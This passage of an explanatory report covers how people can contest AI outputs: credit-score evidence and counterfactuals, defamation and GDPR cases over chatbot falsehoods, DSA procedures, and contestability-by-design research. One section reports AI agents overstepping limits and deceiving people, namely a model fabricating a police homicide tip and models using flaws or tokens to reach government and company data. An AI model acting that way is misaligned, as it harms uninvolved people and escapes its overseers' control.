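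The extra information can still be worth having. A lender with a threshold of 0.80 in effect treats a default as four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. With that weighting, the extra information reduces the total for mistakes from 144 (36 defaults × 4) to 134 (78 wrong refusals + 14 defaults × 4). That gives the lender a reason to consider Ana's rent, but it doesn't mean that applicants as a group will suffer fewer wrong refusals.

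Nobody may know the 85 per cent figure, because the lender has never collected data on rent. Ana then has to persuade a loan officer that her record makes enough of a difference. The officer may reasonably suspect that applicants send only flattering evidence, so a complete set of bank statements would be more convincing than a few receipts. A student accused of cheating is in a similar position when showing a teacher early drafts or a document's version history.

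Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers have the most reason to consider such evidence when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person. So a conflict ratio of one third would be a good reason for the officer to read Ana's bank statements. But some people will have no evidence to offer. For example, someone who looks certain to default but would win the lottery and repay the loan can't prove that in advance.

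### What counterfactuals reveal and what they hide

Huang and Grote's assessment of counterfactual explanations is more mixed because they consider more kinds of failure. Counterfactuals can provide direct evidence of discrimination, as in the case of Kenji, a job applicant whom an employer's model would have selected if he were white.

The employer has to test the right change, though. A model that rejects a woman who is not white might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but select her if both were. With three characteristics that the employer may not use, each with one alternative value, there are seven combinations to test, and with five there are 31. The same counterfactual can also be more useful to one person than another. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work.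 Another applicant with the same test results might have no such evidence.

Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, could also learn from a counterfactual that the hospital's model had relied on his diet. He would still need to know enough medicine to see why his condition makes the prediction doubtful. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is potential overruling evidence, and the counterfactual shows him that the diagnosis is relevant.

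Clerical mistakes, outdated records and wrong formulas are much harder to find by testing counterfactuals, because nobody knows in advance which one would expose them.

### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose that the affected person should choose which counterfactuals to test, up to a fixed number. With five queries, Ana might enter her real income, a different postcode, a longer credit history, a smaller loan, and then her real income and the different postcode together. This would stop the lender from choosing the explanation that suited it best. Ana could test the suspicions she finds most plausible first or spread her queries over different kinds of features.

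Someone affected by a decision may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this with a patient who can't explain a headache until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could help people choose what to ask, and that operators could publish the features that matter most on average. This would cost much more than sending everyone an automatic explanation.

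Queries could also reveal the model to competitors or fraudsters. Suppose the bureau's score is a weighted sum of 40 variables plus a constant. Then 41 well-chosen queries that return exact scores would reveal the whole formula. A limit on queries per person doesn't protect the model if people share their results, since nine people with five queries each have 45 in total. The bureau could round the scores or return only "approve" or "refuse", but then Ana would learn less too. The answers can sometimes also expose sensitive information about other people.

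A related risk is that applicants will game the score. An applicant who learns that a different job title raises it may change the title without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off are often better able to exploit such knowledge, which could increase inequality over time.

The bureau could reduce both risks by accepting only values that the person can document. That would work for Ana's income query, since she has a payslip. But she couldn't document a postcode where she doesn't live, so she couldn't test whether her address counted against her. A regulator or an independent case worker could run such tests for her and tell her only whether the result changed. If the model's inputs don't include a characteristic such as race, they would have to test features that may stand in for it, like the postcode.

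### When the decision-maker's own standard is wrong

The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues takes the lender's aim and threshold as given, so Ana can't use it to argue that the 0.80 threshold is too strict. Similarly, a student can't use it to argue that a school shouldn't penalise using AI in exams.

It also excludes some discrimination. Suppose people of a certain nationality default more often because employers discriminate against them. A model that uses nationality could then estimate everyone's probability of repayment correctly, and all its refusals would be epistemically correct but could still be unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise this and deliberately leave it to research on fairness. A counterfactual that changes only the nationality would be much more useful here than better evidence about repayment.

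A lender's real aim may also differ from the one the applicant assumes. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender could use credit scoring to avoid defaults, to maximise profit or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. If it wants to maximise profit, it may not want Ana as a customer even if she proves that she would repay. A predatory lender could use accurate predictions to find people in poorly served areas who will accept excessive interest rates. Its customers have a serious complaint, but evidence about the predictions' accuracy would not support it.

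For such complaints, Selbst and Barocas would require records of the values and constraints that shaped the model and of how the organisation uses its output. Organisations might publish these records in advance as an impact statement or have to disclose them in a lawsuit. Freiesleben and colleagues rely instead on a lender that wants to discover its mistakes. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the lender does not want to discover them.

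## Outputs about people where nobody takes a decision

Ana's lender told her that it had refused her application. Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act and the duty to give reasons all apply to decisions like this one, as do most methods for showing that a model misjudged someone. Now suppose one of Ana's neighbours asks a chatbot about her, and it falsely replies that a court convicted her of loan fraud. The neighbour repeats this to two other people on the street. Like the job candidate whom a chatbot described falsely, Ana has no decision to contest, and nobody tells her what the chatbot said.

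### The six steps without a decision

Discovery is the hardest of the six steps in Ana's challenge here, because the conversation is private and the chatbot may give a different answer if she asks about herself. She will probably learn of the claim only if someone who has heard it tells her.

Ana also has a harder time getting an explanation than she did with the bureau, which could show her the false income figure. A chatbot generates its answer from patterns in its training data, sometimes together with web pages it has retrieved, so there may be no false entry about Ana anywhere. The conversation log might show which pages the chatbot used, but it belongs to the neighbour's account, and the provider has a good reason not to share it with anyone else.

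Ana then has to decide whether to object without knowing how many people have read the claim. She has no lender to write to, and the button for reporting a bad answer is on her neighbour's screen. The provider may reply that its chatbot can make mistakes, which is true, but unless it also defends or withdraws the claim, Ana has nothing to argue against. Even if the provider accepts her objection, it can only try to change future answers, and the people on her street will go on believing the claim unless somebody corrects them.

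If a landlord relied heavily on the chatbot's answer to turn Ana away, she could try to argue that the answer was itself an automated decision, as the Court of Justice held for credit scores in SCHUFA. If the answer only leads to gossip, she needs laws that don't depend on a decision, mainly defamation law and the data protection rules on accuracy.

### Suing over a false statement

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that harm their reputation, even if they have never dealt with the publisher. In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first over defamation by a chatbot. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint unrelated to Walters, and the summary falsely described it as a complaint against him for fraud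 and embezzlement.

A Georgia state court dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate answers, and the journalist admitted that he didn't believe this one (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025). As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He could not do so (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him*, 2025). The court also refused to make a provider automatically liable for every falsehood its model generates (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025).

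Ana would have a better case than Walters, because she is a private person and her neighbour believed the claim. But she is also less likely to hear about it. A reader who doubts a claim may check it with the person concerned, while one who believes it may avoid them. The falsehoods that people learn about from readers are therefore often the ones that did the least damage.

Customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, began cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the falsehoods appeared in an AI-generated answer at the top of the results, and Google also suggested searches about a settlement when managers typed the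 company's name.

Wolf River Electric's managers tried Google's correction tools without success and sued in March 2025. The summons gave Google 21 days to answer (Wolf River Electric, 2025). PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counts the case among at least six such lawsuits in the United States within two years. The case had reached federal court by July 2025 (Today's General Counsel, *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations*, 2025). It was still undecided in November 2025, when the latest detailed reports appeared.

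German courts have been quicker to hold a company responsible. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. According to ASIS International, Google did not correct them even after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter. Search engines usually have some protection from defamation claims because they direct users to pages that other people control, and Google argued that it was not responsible for the summaries either. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported in June that a Munich court had rejected this defence. Google disputes the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

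Forrester (2026) writes in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. This matters most when every page behind an answer is true. If one page reports that an Ana committed fraud and another gives the address of a different Ana, an AI summary can merge the two women. Neither page is wrong, so the second Ana can't ask either website for a correction, and only the company that generated the summary can fix it.

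A pending American case may involve a similar mix-up. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The series is about his attempts to get a confession from another prisoner who was serving a life sentence, so the system may have confused the two men. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene then filed an amended complaint alleging that Google kept publishing falsehoods long after he told the company they were wrong. He has not yet proved these allegations.

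Like Wolf River, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could point to a business loss. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) records his claim that an AI summary falsely called him a sex offender and led to the cancellation of a concert. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears, but his lawsuit is about the harm it had already done. People like Ana rarely have a loss as easy to document as a cancelled concert, and few can afford to sue Google.

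### The right to accuracy and correction

The GDPR offers a cheaper route, because a complaint to a data protection authority is free. Under Article 5(1)(d), a controller must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand a correction, and Article 18 lets them require the controller to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks whether the data is accurate. Under Article 19, the controller must also tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These rules apply even if nobody has made a decision based on the data, but they protect only living people, so a company like Wolf River couldn't use them.

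The best-known test of these rules began when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had accused him of a crime. But the answer gave his correct home town, the correct number and sex of his children, and roughly the right age gap between the boys. These details could make the story convincing to someone who knew him slightly.

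Holmen discovered the claim only because he was the user. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb (2025), a digital rights group in Vienna, then filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produced accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data, have the recipients of the output notified, and fine OpenAI.

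OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). The Norwegian authority does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

OpenAI's warnings about mistakes helped it against Walters's defamation claim, but they should help less under the GDPR's accuracy rule. A defamation court asks what a reader would have understood, which a warning can affect. The accuracy rule concerns the data themselves, and a false claim that someone was convicted of murder is just as inaccurate with a warning underneath. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes a similar objection from noyb.

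The best counter-argument is that under Article 5, how accurate data must be depends on the purpose of the processing. The UK's data protection regulator accepted in a 2024 consultation that a model used to write fiction doesn't need to be as accurate as one people use for facts. That argument is weak when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot who a real person is, because the only sensible purpose of the answer is to inform.

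### Why a model is harder to correct than a record

To correct Ana's file, the bureau replaces one income figure, and every later score uses the new one. A language model has no separate entry for Ana to correct, because it consists of billions of numbers that jointly determine which words it is likely to produce. A provider that wants to stop the model from repeating a false claim has several options, all imperfect.

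The developer can block the output. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter is quick and fairly reliable, but it also suppresses true information and affects everyone with the same name.

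The provider can have the chatbot search the web before it answers. When Neowin tried Holmen's question after OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer about him (*ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*). Neowin also reports noyb's concern that the false information may still be in the model. Searching doesn't guarantee accuracy, since AI Overviews also draw on web pages and can still be wrong.

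Changing the model itself, as noyb requested, is a more fundamental fix but a less predictable one. Researchers can edit single facts in a model, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that these edits often failed to change related facts that should have changed too. A model edited to answer "no" when asked whether Ana committed fraud might still give the length of her sentence when asked about her time in prison. Removing the false claim from the training data and retraining the model would be very expensive, and it wouldn't work if the data never contained the claim.

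A correction to a model is also hard to check. Ana can read her file once to confirm that the bureau has fixed it. But if the chatbot makes the false claim in one answer out of 200, she could ask 20 times and still have about a 90 per cent chance of not seeing it (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). She would need to ask about 600 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The alleged falsehoods in Keene's complaint also changed over time. In May 2025 one summary described him as being in prison for murder, and in June 2026 another also named the town, so a filter for the first statement could easily miss the second.

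Regulators also disagree about whether a model contains any personal data to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, so people have rights over the inputs and outputs but not over the model. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous.

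If nobody ever sees the false claim again, Ana has most of what she needs, whatever remains in the model, so the dispute matters less for her. Her main concern is that the provider can drop a filter in the next version without telling her. An authority could respond by ordering the provider to prevent the claim from appearing, by whatever method it chooses, and to test every new version for it.

### A false tip to the police

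AI agents, which carry out tasks such as filling in web forms with little supervision, can affect people who don't use them, even without sending a user any output. In an automated test Anthropic was running on 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

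The page contained no description of a suspect. The tip ended with a request for the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

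Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip was made, and had not known about it for the first 72.

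The police could have contested the tip, but they had no reason to. Anonymous, rather vague messages from supposed witnesses are normal on such a site. The police didn't know that a machine had written this one, and they had nobody to reply to.

The people with more at stake would have known even less. Suppose the spam filter had missed the tip and detectives had questioned a man who often walked down that street. He might have learned that someone had reported seeing a suspect there. He could have denied involvement, but he couldn't have argued that the witness didn't exist. The victim's family might have heard of a new lead and then nothing more. Neither he nor the family had any dealings with Anthropic, and only Anthropic had the records showing where the tip came from.

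Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip alongside other cases. Claude models also ran commands on a university's server through a software flaw, and used access tokens to reach data behind a local government's property map and a state agency's dashboard. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved but named none of the organisations in the report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

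This is a reasonable way to protect the agencies, but it leaves out the people whose information they hold. A homeowner can't tell whether the map was her county's, so she can't ask what the model retrieved. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no case involved customer data, but outsiders can't verify this.

They would know even less if Anthropic had not published a report. According to The Verge, which Bot Mutiny cites, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites by guessing during a security test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

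### Procedures for people with no contract

Online platforms have long faced complaints from people who aren't their customers. Someone may find a false accusation about themselves on a social network they have never joined. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most online services since February 2024, gives such people a procedure:

- Article 16 lets anyone report content they consider illegal to a service that stores it for users. The service must confirm receipt, decide carefully and without arbitrariness, and tell the person what it decided and how to challenge the decision.
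- Article 17 protects the uploader. A service that removes or restricts a post must state the facts and the rule it relied on, and whether it used automated tools.
- Article 20 gives both sides at least six months to complain to the platform about its decision, free of charge. The platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone.
- Article 21 lets either side take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Its decision isn't binding, but it usually costs the person little or nothing.

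Small platforms are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. If Ana's neighbour posted the chatbot's answer on a large social network, Ana could use all of this without having an account there.

Ana probably can't use the DSA's reporting procedure against the chatbot's provider, because the procedure covers information that a service stores at a user's request, and the neighbour supplied only the question. The chatbot's answer is better read as the provider's own content, so the provider can't claim the protection from liability that the law gives to hosts.

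Lawmakers could extend the procedure to AI answers with some changes. A person filing a DSA report has to give the content's location, normally its web address, but an answer in a private chat has no public address. Ana could instead supply the question, the date and a screenshot, and the provider could put the same question to the AI several times to see whether the claim appears again.

A less obvious problem is that a chatbot's output has no uploader. If a politician flags a true story about a bribe for removal from a social network, its author can demand reasons and appeal. If the politician asks a chatbot's provider to suppress the same story, nobody who would want to defend it is notified. Providers could publish statistics on the claims they block, or let an outside body review a sample, so that the procedure doesn't become an easy way to hide the truth.

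The DSA also depends on people being able to find what they want to report. Posts are often public, so friends and strangers can alert the person concerned. They usually can't see a private conversation or a tip in a police database, so they can't alert anyone to it, however good the complaints procedure is.

### What an output or an agent could carry

The output itself could carry some of the missing information, most simply in a label that identifies it as coming from an AI system. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent labels its web requests with a cryptographic signature so that a website can verify where they came from.

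A signature would have reached the Philadelphia site's server but not necessarily the officer reading the tips. To make sure the officer knew, the model would have had to write in the form that it was an AI system. Adding that sentence would have taken almost no effort and might have exposed the false tip on the first day.

The label is more useful if it also identifies who is responsible. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system should have an identifier that the people it deals with could use to look up information about it. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues designed a way for an agent to prove who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do. Their design builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Someone who receives an email from an agent could then find out whether to complain to the provider,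 the business using the agent, or both.

Web crawlers, the programs that search engines use to read websites, are a precedent for a contact point. Well-behaved crawlers identify themselves in every request, often with a link to a page that explains how to block them or reach their owner. An agent could give a similar address for complaints. The address would have to work for people without an account, unlike the feedback button in a chatbot.

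The person who receives the complaint needs a record of what happened. An earlier paper by Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed activity logs for agents. The AI Act will require providers and operators to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but most chatbots and browsing agents aren't in that category. In Philadelphia, both sides had kept a record, so the police could find the tip 81 days later. If the site had deleted spam after 30 days, the police could not have checked whether anyone had acted on the tip.

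None of this helps people who never see the output, like Ana or the man on the street. They depend on a duty to notify. The GDPR has one for security breaches. A controller must normally tell the authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but these go to the authorities. Under a 72-hour rule, Anthropic would have told the police by 1 October instead of 7 October. That would have saved six of the 81 days, because the 72 hours start only when the company finds out. A duty to notify therefore achieves little unless companies also monitor what their agents do.

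### Privacy and overload

To notify Ana about her neighbour's conversation, the provider would have to search private chats for her name, work out which Ana the user meant, and find her address. The notice would also reveal that somebody had been asking about her. People ask chatbots about violent partners, and a notice to the partner could put the person who asked in danger.

A safer option is for the provider to notify the reader. Once it knows that the claim is false, it could add a correction to the conversations in which the claim appeared. The neighbour would learn the truth without Ana learning who had asked. noyb made a similar request when it asked OpenAI to inform the recipients of the false output about Holmen. The provider would still need to keep conversations long enough to find the affected ones, which conflicts with users' interest in having them deleted. It could search only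 after someone like Ana had reported a specific claim.

Identifying an agent's operator also reduces that person's privacy. A tenant might use an agent to ask ten landlords about their rules on pets without wanting her own landlord to know. The agent could carry a code that reveals nothing by itself but lets the provider trace the user when an authority or court demands it. This protects the tenant, but anyone with a complaint must first go through the provider.

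The other objection is that people would stop reading the notices. Suppose a provider's agents contact a million outsiders a day and 1 per cent of the messages contain a mistake. Ten thousand notices would go out each day, many about a misspelt name or a wrong opening time. Someone who had received five of these might well delete the sixth without learning that an agent had reported him to the police.

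This is a good argument against notifying people about everything, but it hardly applies to labels and contact points, which people need to read only when something goes wrong. Notices could be limited to serious matters, such as an accusation of a crime, a false statement about someone's health, or a submission to the police, a court or an employer. For most AI outputs, the law lets the provider decide what is serious enough to tell an outsider.

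## Building systems that outsiders can challenge

An organisation can build an AI system with challenges in mind instead of just dealing with complaints as they arrive. Ana's lender could handle her complaint much more easily if it had kept a record of the income figure it used, written down why it refuses people below its cut-off, and given someone the power to make exceptions. Researchers have studied such preparations for about a decade. They first studied professionals who use AI in their own work, and only later people in Ana's position.

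### From expert users to contestability by design

In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues wrote about contestability while developing software for evaluating psychotherapists' sessions. Lyons and colleagues recount that Hirsch's team worried somebody might use the software's ratings as "a blunt assessment tool". The team recommended testing the model to make it more accurate, training the people who use it, and monitoring it for systemic problems. They also wanted its output to be legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace a rating to its origin. A therapist could then correct a mistake or record a disagreement.

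Ana would benefit from the testing and monitoring without knowing about them. The training and confidence scores would not help her, because she never sees the bureau's software.

In a 2019 paper on the GDPR's right to human intervention, Marco Almada argued that organisations should prevent disputes as well as settle them, an approach Almada called "contestability by design". A representative sample of the people a system will affect would help design it, so that they could point out risks early. A group of borrowers might have asked why the lender's application form doesn't show applicants the income that the bureau has on file. If the form had displayed "€1,100 a month" and asked Ana to confirm it, she could have fixed the mistake then instead of contesting it later.

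In 2022 Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined this work into a framework that covers a system's whole life. They reviewed papers published between 2016 and 2021 and sorted the recommendations into five features of a system and six practices for developing one. Most of the papers were theoretical, so the framework lists plausible ideas that nobody had yet tested together.

### What the framework offers an affected person

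Built-in safeguards limit what a system can do on its own. For example, a lender could run every application through a second system owned by an outside organisation, and have a person examine any case where the two disagree. This would check the lender's model and protect applicants without their having to ask. But it wouldn't help Ana if both systems used the same false income.

Interactive control lets people adjust or override an output. It mainly serves the operator's staff, such as a loan officer who can set a score aside. Affected people get a weaker version that lets them add context to the data. Ana could attach a note about her new job to her file, but this would achieve little if the model didn't use notes.

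Under the framework, explanations are mainly for affected people, who should learn that a decision has been made, how to contest it, and why the operator considers it a good one. The operator must also be able to reproduce the decision, so it has to keep the inputs, the decision rules and the exact version of the model. These records help its engineers find faults, and they also help Ana by preventing the lender from testing her objection on a newer model than the one that scored her.

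Human review is the feature closest to an ordinary appeal. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and must respond to the person's arguments. People could object through representatives or as a group, and the operator could publish past appeals so that people could compare their treatment. Human review also serves as quality control for the operator, and it is the only feature that can lead directly to a new decision for Ana.

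Tools for scrutiny, such as accuracy figures and descriptions of the training data, let outsiders examine the whole system. Ana would probably never read them, but a consumer organisation might use them to discover that the model marks down entire districts.

The six practices affect her less directly:

| Practice | What the operator gains | What an affected person gains |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before development | It finds risks while changes are still cheap | The operator can make a route to review a condition of launching the system |
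| "Agonistic" development, which treats disagreement as useful | It learns early where people's values conflict | People can dispute the system's aims and data, if anyone listens |
| Quality assurance during development | It finds errors and bias before launch | There are fewer wrong decisions to contest |
| Quality assurance after launch | It notices when performance declines | One person's successful appeal can lead to a correction for others |
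| Education about the system | Its staff misread outputs less often | People learn how the system can go wrong |
| Third-party oversight | It can show secrets to a trusted body instead of the public | An expert can examine the model on their behalf |

Anyone assessing a product described as "contestable by design" should check for human review before giving credit for the other ten elements.

### Appeals after the event

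Most of the Australian responses that Lyons and colleagues analysed treated contesting as an appeal after a decision, and few considered how to build it into a system. Respondents generally proposed procedures already used for human decisions. The Law Council of Australia, for instance, suggested challenging a public body through an internal review, then an independent regulator, then the courts. For private companies, it suggested internal dispute resolution followed by a regulator.

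Many respondents wanted a human to carry out the review. The National Australia Bank warned that human review could introduce bias and make results hard to reproduce. Few respondents discussed the design of the AI system itself. Of those, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, proposed building due process into the system, and some health organisations considered how clinicians could question its output.

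Lyons and colleagues offer several explanations for this preference. The existing procedures may be the best ones, or people may favour what they know and have trouble imagining alternatives. The responses aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Because they came mostly from academics and companies, they also don't show what borrowers or benefit claimants would want.

Australia's "robodebt" scandal shows that successful appeals may not stop an unlawful system. Over four years, the government used an automated system to compare welfare payments with tax returns and demand money from people. It sent letters pressing them to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. Some people won at a tribunal, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action.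 A lawful design would have protected everyone, including the many people who never appealed.

Design can't replace appeals, though. Borrowers in a workshop may foresee that files will contain errors, but not that a telephone company will report the wrong income for Ana.

### A camera car that residents could challenge

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to a public service in Amsterdam. The city already enforces parking rules with camera cars. Software reads number plates and checks them against a national register. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for an innocent explanation, such as unloading. Drivers have six weeks to appeal a fine through a website that shows them the photographs.

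The researchers imagined a similar car that detects rubbish and worked with a filmmaker on a two-minute video about it. In the video, residents feel watched, the system mistakes other objects for rubbish, and rubbish piles up because the system's predictions have become outdated. The residents receive an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, removes personal data before the cars transmit anything, has people check the images, and regularly updates the model.

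Seven experts at the researchers' university graded a rough version. The researchers then revised it, showed it to 17 civil servants in Amsterdam who worked with AI, and interviewed them. The civil servants broadly supported the idea but described 13 obstacles, many of them in the city's own organisation.

The city often had no way to receive or use residents' feedback. Its software for reporting faults accepted reports from staff but not directly from residents, and developers couldn't use residents' corrections to retrain a model. Supplier contracts typically lasted three years, so the city might have to wait for the next one to demand more transparency. It would also need enough knowledgeable staff to talk to people. One civil servant compared this to freedom of information requests, where the staff were two years behind.

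A more awkward problem was that some people complain more than others. Wealthier neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and so get better service. The real pilot project behind the video was partly meant to correct this by having cars look for rubbish everywhere. If the city adjusted the system after every complaint, it could bring the inequality back. A lender has the same problem if it corrects only the files of applicants confident enough to object.

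Alfrink and colleagues derived five "loops" from the interviews. Through three of them, residents can contest a single decision, the development of a system, or the policy behind it. For the other two, the city should collect the results of individual appeals and pass them to its developers and its policymakers. The researchers found that it rarely did this.

The study is limited because the researchers did not ask residents what they thought, and ten of the 17 civil servants worked in innovation and research, where they dealt mostly with pilot projects. Because the car existed only in a film, the study shows what officials expected to go wrong, but not whether the features would work. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) also evaluated their ideas with practitioners.

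### Checking a decision against written norms

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed Algocate to automate part of the argument over a contested decision. The system compares the decision with norms from outside the model, such as a written rule or a set of earlier decisions that people accept as correct. The affected person states why the decision should have been different, and the system looks for a norm that supports either that claim or the decision.

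Suppose Ana's lender has written down two norms:

1. Approve loans of up to €8,000 for applicants who earn at least €1,900 a month and have missed no payments in two years.
2. Refuse any loan that would bring an applicant's total repayments above 35 per cent of income.

Ana already repays €500 a month on other debts, and the new loan would add €250. Repayments would take 68 per cent of her recorded income of €1,100, so the second norm supports the refusal. She objects that she earns €2,300 and has never missed a payment. If her payslip confirms the higher income, the share falls to 33 per cent. The first norm then requires approval, and the second no longer forbids it. The system can reach this result without any information about how the bureau's model works.

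This method depends on a complete and consistent set of norms. If Ana also had a forgotten debt of €100 a month, her repayments would take 37 per cent of her income, and one norm would require approval while the other required refusal. If she pointed to nine years of punctual rent payments, neither norm would cover her argument.

A program can at least report when its rules don't settle a case. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a rule checker that can label a situation as outside the scope of its rules, undecided or contradictory. When a case is undecided, the checker asks the user for information that may be missing. A lender using such a checker should send all three kinds of case to a person, because a gap or contradiction in the rules doesn't show that refusing the loan was right.

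Some norms are also hard to translate into code. A computer can calculate whether repayments exceed 35 per cent of income, but a duty to treat customers "fairly" needs interpretation. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes a related method of monitoring decisions and predicts that it will work best where the regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world. Ana's dispute depends on a fact about the outside world, so somebody has to verify her payslip before the result of the check is reliable.

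Past decisions can fill some of the gaps. If loan officers approved 170 of 200 earlier applicants with similar incomes and debts, Ana has a good argument for the same treatment. But if those officers were prejudiced against people from her district, their decisions would be a biased standard for judging her application. The lender also writes its own rules, so passing the check shows only that the lender followed them.

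### Decisions as arguments that people can attack

Computational argumentation represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. A person can add an argument, and the computer recalculates the result. The position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* argues that contestable AI needs this kind of exchange, in which a machine explains its output step by step and assesses people's objections.

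In one common method, each argument starts with a weight *b* between 0 and 1. Let *A* be the strength of the arguments attacking it and *S* the strength of those supporting it. Its final strength is

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* ≥ *S*, and *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) otherwise.

Suppose the lender approves a loan if the claim "Ana can afford this loan" has a final score above 0.5. The claim starts at 0.5. Her punctual repayments support it with a strength of 0.4, and her recorded income attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.4, so the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the lender refuses the loan.

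Ana adds that her payslip shows a higher income, which attacks the argument about her recorded income. If the payslip has a weight of 0.9, that argument drops from 0.8 to 0.08. The claim that she can afford the loan rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, and the lender approves. Ana can see which argument counted against her and what her reply changed.

Language models can supply the arguments. In 2024 Gabriel Freedman and colleagues had models write arguments for and against a factual claim and give each a weight. A fixed formula then calculated the verdict. This was roughly as accurate as having models reason step by step. It also partly addresses the worry about faithfulness, because the verdict follows from the displayed arguments and weights, although nobody can see why the language model chose those weights.

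The outcome can depend on the weights. If the payslip had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the claim would reach only 0.42 and the lender would still refuse Ana. In this example, she wins only if the payslip's weight is above 0.5. A lender that sets the weights can therefore let applicants argue as much as they like with little risk of having to reverse its decisions.

Repetition can also distort the result. The same method combines supporting arguments by subtracting each one's strength from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting the product from 1. Five arguments with a strength of 0.2 therefore have a joint strength of 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. An applicant with professional help could reach that strength by presenting one weak point in five different ways, unless someone notices that they are the same point.

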